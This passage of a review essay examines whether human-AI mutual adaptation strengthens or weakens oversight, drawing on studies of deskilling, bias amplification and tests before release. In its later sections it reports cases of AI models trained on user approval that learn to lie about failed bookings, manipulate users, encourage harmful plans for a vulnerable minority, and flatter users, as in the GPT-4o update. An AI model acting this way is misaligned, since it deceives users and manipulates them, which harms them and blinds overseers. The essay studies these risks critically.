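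When a company trains each new model on decisions that people made with help from the last one, results can improve or worsen. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) sets out the conditions for both outcomes. If a model's answers are worth 80% of the best possible and people who use it make up half the shortfall, they reach 90%. The next model learns from their answers, and the following rounds reach 95% and 97.5%. If people instead lose two points each round by copying carelessly, the scores fall to 78% and then 76%. The paper also reports an experiment in which 1,408 people solved knapsack problems, where the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A computer can calculate the best answer, so researchers can distinguish improvement from mere agreement between people and the model.

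In most of these designs, people influence their partner only through their own behaviour. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Munje and colleagues, 2024), fifty participants played a cooking game repeatedly with an AI teammate. Between rounds, some of them could read the decision tree that their teammate followed and change it directly, for example to make the teammate fetch plates sooner.

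Teams improved more when people could edit the tree than when they could only read it. This fits the evidence from EluciDebug, an email classifier that also let people correct the reasons it showed them. However, black-box teammates performed better than the readable ones, and a simple hand-written cooperation strategy beat them all. The study gives little reason to think that editing would make up for starting with a much worse model.

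### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In the sugar beet study, a biologist corrected a neural network that may have detected signs of disease she couldn't see. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since studied how people can learn from a network with superhuman skill. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, worked with AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Their method had four stages:

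1. They searched AlphaZero's internal representations for patterns that distinguished the line of play it chose from a worse one. They called each pattern a concept.
2. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions.
3. They discarded concepts that were already well represented in human games.
4. They gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on new puzzles.

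All four grandmasters solved a larger share of the new puzzles than of those they were given at the start, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. Each saw only a few dozen puzzles, and no comparison group studied ordinary chess positions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the type of puzzle. The second stage is still a useful idea for explanations in general, because it tests whether a learner can use a concept before an expert spends time on it.

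Only the grandmasters changed, so the adaptation went one way. A mutual version would use their mistakes to choose the next concept or to find better examples of one they had misunderstood.

### Robots that negotiate in ordinary language

With language models, people can tell a robot what α leaves out. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MICoBot, a system that divides household tasks with a person through conversation. Either partner can propose who should do a step and accept or decline the other's proposals. MICoBot then assigns the remaining steps based on estimates of the robot's chance of success and the person's willingness to help.

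In tests with a real robot and 18 people, MICoBot completed more tasks and gave users a better experience than a system that relied on a language model alone. A person with a good reason to move the left bottle first could say so, which is clearly better than having to push a joystick until the robot changes course. The tests took about an hour and a half per person, or 27 hours in total, so they show that a robot can adjust to someone during a task, but not whether the two would work better together after months.

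### What the successes have in common

The word "mutual" covers very different kinds of change in these studies:

| Study | People | What changed in the person | What changed in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table carrying | 69 | Choice of plan | Estimate of α, and whether to yield |
| Hackers' forum | 2 | Concept maps | Classifier |
| Cybathlon 2016 | 2 | Brain signals | Decoder |
| Cooking game | 50 | Way of playing and of editing the teammate | Decision tree, through the person's edits |
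| AlphaZero | 4 | Ability to solve puzzles | Nothing |

The more convincing studies measured success in a way that didn't depend on either partner's opinion, such as a race time or the best solution to a puzzle. They also gave people repeated chances to see the effects of their actions. In the successful Cybathlon studies and the cooking game, the machine stayed the same long enough for people to learn how it behaved. This is consistent with research on changing menus, where slow and predictable changes caused fewer problems. But nobody has varied the pace of updates in a long experiment while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence for slow updates comes from comparing different studies.

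The samples are too small to show how often mutual adaptation works. When 9 of 16 people switch to a robot's plan, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 33% to 77%. Two successful pilots are even weaker evidence about other users, since a method that worked for only 22% of people would still succeed with both members of a random pair about 5% of the time. The pilots were also motivated competitors with expert support rather than a random pair, and medal-winning teams have more reason to publish their training methods than teams eliminated in the first round.

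Small studies can still show that something is possible. The brain-signal measurements are strong evidence that two people with severe paralysis learned to produce clearer signals while using a decoder that also changed. But a disabled person deciding whether to spend months training with a similar device also needs to know how many people try it and fail, and that information is missing.

### The case for bidirectional alignment

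Some researchers want to extend mutual adaptation from particular tasks to AI in general. Alignment usually means making an AI system behave as people intend. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, argues that this is only half of the problem. It says developers also need to help people understand AI systems, judge them critically and adjust their own behaviour as the systems change.

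There are good reasons for people and machines to adapt to each other. People's goals change as they use a system. One email user, for example, discovered that they wanted to block a shop's advertisements but keep its receipts. A model trained once on people's earlier preferences would not reflect such changes. People also can't give useful feedback about a system they misunderstand, so helping them understand it should improve what the system learns from them.

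The framework organises existing research but doesn't test whether two-way adaptation works better than a good static system with a well-trained user. *Socioduality* (2026) points out that mutual adaptation can lead to divergence, stagnation or escalation as well as alignment. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that systems which learn interactively are nowhere near ready for consequential decisions, and that their learning loops aren't designed to provide oversight. The claim about readiness is too sweeping now that some coding tools learn from what programmers accept, but the claim about oversight fits most of the evidence here. The robot, racing and chess studies measured performance or trust, not whether people got better at catching the machine's mistakes.

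Values are also harder to measure than race times. If someone talks to an assistant about politics every day for a year and the two agree more by the end, the assistant may have learned the person's views, or the person may have adopted the assistant's. A study of bidirectional alignment would have to tell these apart, but an agreement score would rise in both cases.

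## Does mutual adaptation strengthen or weaken oversight?

Whether mutual adaptation strengthens or weakens oversight depends on whether it makes people better or worse at noticing a system's mistakes. Good arguments support either result, and most of the evidence covers only the person or only the system.

### Knowing where to look

Suppose an AI processes 100 invoices a day and gets 10 wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 20 closely. If the reviewer picks 20 at random, they find 2 of the mistakes on average. If they have learned that 8 of the 10 mistakes are in the 20 invoices from foreign suppliers, they can check those and find 8. The system can also learn to flag the domestic invoices it is likely to get wrong, which gives the reviewer a chance of catching the other two.

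Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, argues that explanations let people and machines adapt to each other and build a shared mental model of what the task is, how the system works, what each partner is good at, and who should step in when. A reviewer who knew all this would oversee the system better. However, the argument relies on explanations, and in experiments these often failed to help people notice errors. Tong himself lists deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill through lack of use, among the reasons such partnerships fail.

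### A more accurate reviewer can be a worse check

A reviewer can catch an AI's mistake only if they don't make the same mistake themselves. The share of cases that both get wrong is

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(person wrong, given that the AI is wrong)

Suppose the AI is wrong in 15% of cases and the reviewer, working alone, in 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of cases. Now suppose that after a year with the AI, the reviewer's own error rate has fallen to 12%, but they have come to share some of its mistakes and are wrong in two-thirds of the cases it gets wrong. Both are then wrong in 10% of cases. The reviewer has become more accurate, but the number of mistakes that go unnoticed has more than tripled.

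Adaptation strengthens oversight when people learn where the AI fails, but the same people can also learn to judge the way the AI does, which weakens their oversight.

### How a small bias grows

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how people pick up an AI's errors, in experiments with 1,401 participants. The main experiment had three stages:

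1. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Another 50 people judged sets of faces, saw the network's answer to each and could then change their own.

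The people in the third stage answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the network's answers. While working with the network they averaged 56.3%, and they reached 61.4% by the last block of trials. These figures count only their first answer for each set of faces, given before they saw the network's answer for that set. They had therefore begun to judge the faces differently and were not just copying the network.

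The network exaggerated the original bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If a network can't predict individual answers but 53% of them are "more sad", it makes the fewest errors by answering "more sad" every time. The network did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels with this small bias. When they added the same bias to otherwise accurate labels, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. A system that learns from an overseer's corrections could exaggerate a slight bias in the same way if the corrections are inconsistent.

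People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become more biased. They also changed their own answers less often, in 11% of disagreements compared with 33% for people who saw the network's.

In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates by a comparable amount, but people thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one had. Overseers may therefore not notice when an AI is biasing their judgment.

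The experiments do not show a bias growing over months. Glickman and Sharot ran the feedback loop only once, without retraining the network on the third group's answers, and they did not test whether people stayed biased after the session.

### What a group loses

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that an AI does not. In their experiments, AI advice made individuals more accurate but made their answers more alike, and their unique knowledge shrank. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

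When people follow the same AI, each person can become more accurate while their majority vote becomes less accurate. If five people are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If all five follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person improves by 10 percentage points, but the vote is right only 80% of the time because four of the votes just repeat the fifth.

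Organisations that rely on second opinions could lose protection if both reviewers have learned the task from the same AI system, because they may share its blind spots. This could weaken the EU AI Act's safeguard that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the AI's advice to preserve differences between people, and report that this worked well for both individuals and groups.

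### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence from real work is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

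Budzyń and colleagues compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived:

| Unassisted examinations | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The 6-percentage-point fall in the detection rate was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall in adenomas per examination was not quite significant, and doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance was part of the cause.

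The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. Workload may also have changed, since the second period included 1,382 examinations with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. There is also some evidence against a loss of skills. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from such systems over time.

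If deskilling is real, it would also complicate the evidence that AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. Where the same doctors did examinations both with and without AI, part of that gap could have arisen because they had become worse at working without it.

The study measured how well doctors worked without the AI, not whether they noticed growths the AI had missed. But both tasks would take much the same skill, because the AI doesn't mark a growth it misses, so the doctor has to find it alone.

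### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Automation leaves the operator to take over when something goes wrong. This takes more skill than routine work, but automation has removed the routine practice that maintained that skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

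She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors will not have. The Polish endoscopists had 27.6 years of experience on average, nearly all of it without AI. If their detection rate really fell within three months, doctors who train with AI from the start may have even less skill to rely on when they work without it.

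Bainbridge's argument weakens the case for systems that learn when to ask for human review. Such a system handles the easy cases and sends reviewers the hard ones. Reviewers spend their time where it is most useful, but they stop seeing the ordinary cases that would teach them what a hard one looks like, and they get less practice as the system improves.

### Models that learn what users reward

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model on users' approval can lead it to manipulate them. In each of several rounds, a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, held conversations with users simulated by other language models, and the researchers then trained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

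In one test, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned the error. After training on these ratings, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The users had unintentionally trained it to withhold the information they needed to oversee it.

In another test, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful plans such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues designed the test so that only 2% of the users were likely to reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

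A small minority of users is enough for training to favour treating them differently. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users give +1 for sensible advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other 20 do the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice scores 980 − 20 = 960, and giving everyone encouragement scores −960. Giving each group what it rewards scores 1,000, so training favours this. A developer who watches only the average rating would see a small improvement.

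Filtering the training data helped in some tests but backfired in the booking test. When a second model removed conversations it judged harmful, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues studied only simulated users, who may be easier to manipulate than real people. They argue that a small minority of real users probably gives ratings of this kind. This is plausible, but it does not show how often a commercial model would learn to exploit those users.

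### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached real users in the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined the new reward based on users' ratings with several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

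Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the automated tests generally looked good and a small group of users had liked it in a trial. That trial could hardly have worked as an independent check. It relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had added to the training, so a model that had learned to please users would naturally do well.

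Users' liking for flattery extends beyond this update. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers were common across leading models and increased people's trust in and dependence on them. If flattery raises trust, users have less reason to check the answers that most need checking.

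### If a system can change what people want, which wants should it serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the usual assumption that the people giving feedback have fixed preferences. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which instruction to follow, and the choice is harder if it helped to change her mind.

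In their formal model, a person's state of mind, θ, can change at each step, and the system's actions can affect it. The value of an action depends on θ. If the system adds up how the person rates each action at the time, its total is, in simplified form,

total = R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + R(a₃, θ₃) + …

where R(a, θ) is the value that a person in state θ gives to action a. Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes this and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates it +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The system therefore does better by changing Bob than by respecting what he wanted.

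Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Whose wants count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores all earlier objections, so it gives even more reason to influence people |
| The person's at the start | Can lock people into old wants, even if they later change their minds |
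| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their wants, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The person's right now, ignoring all later effects | Makes the system less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
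| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must find the result at least as good as having no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

This choice is implicit in current methods. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that maximise clicks to the first objective. They compare standard RLHF to the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

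Oversight is difficult here because a person's approval is weak evidence in favour of a system that helped to produce it. But holding the system to what the person originally wanted would block useful learning. The email user who learned to tell a shop's advertisements from its receipts, for example, would be stuck with a filter that blocked both. The equations also can't distinguish good influence from bad. The numbers could be the same if the system had persuaded Bob to take up exercise, which he hated at first but came to enjoy.

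Someone therefore has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, ideally a person the system has not influenced. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about this, because people help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose wants count.

### Loops across a whole population

Some effects of mutual adaptation are invisible to any single user. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which people's choices train recommender systems, the systems' suggestions affect people's next choices, and those choices become new training data. One study it cites found that people who received music recommendations bought more and became more alike in what they bought. Another used a traffic simulation and found that navigation apps increased travel time and emissions once enough drivers used them, although each driver was following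 sensible advice.

Predictive policing shows how a feedback loop can appear to confirm itself. Ensign and colleagues simulated a system that sends officers to the district with the highest predicted crime and then learns from the crimes they record. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past records show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. If all the officers go to the first district and record one crime a day, the records after 100 days show 111 crimes against 10. An official who checked the prediction against the records would conclude that it was correct. They reduced the problem by changing how the system counted crimes that officers discovered because it had sent them to a district.

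There is less evidence from real platforms. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that to study the whole feedback loop, researchers would need to know what a platform recommended, how people responded and how the platform then retrained its system, over many rounds. Companies rarely publish these data, so most studies show either how recommendations affect people or how people's choices affect the system.

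### Which safeguards have people tested?

OpenAI was able to reverse the GPT-4o update in about 24 hours because it had saved an earlier version. But going back to an old model does not restore people's earlier judgement if they have lost a skill or adopted a bias, and researchers know little about how long such changes last.

Tests before activation have a weaker record. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery because none measured it specifically. The company has since added such tests and said it will block releases over such problems. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the manipulative models. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to inspect conversations like those in training worked better for obvious harm but could miss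 subtle steering. Tests therefore need to measure the particular harm that the feedback might encourage, without relying on that same feedback.

The Polish centres switched the AI on and off by date, which shows that checking people's work without it is practical. In 1983, Bainbridge proposed giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift. In a flight simulator, ten minutes of manual work helped people notice more automation failures afterwards. Nobody appears to have run a long trial of whether regular practice without AI preserves skill in a job such as colonoscopy.

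Such checks also need many cases. A clinic would need about 820 unassisted examinations before the change and 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each in the three months before AI, so at that rate it would take about five years to collect enough examinations from one doctor for each period. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known answers would give results much sooner, but it would measure only whether they can spot a growth, not how well they move the camera to find it.

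A final option is to make people's learning one of the system's goals. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used records of earlier sessions to train policies that decide what kind of help to give each person and when. A policy might withhold its recommendation if the person would learn more by trying first. They trained some policies to improve the accuracy of decisions and others to improve people's learning about the task.

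In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policies trained for accuracy led to significantly better decisions than other kinds of AI support. The policies trained for learning improved learning only some of the time. This may be partly because learning shows up only later, which makes it harder to measure than accuracy. To support oversight, a policy would also need to teach people where the AI fails, which they can get better at the task without learning. A system meant to train its own overseers would therefore have to test them on its mistakes.
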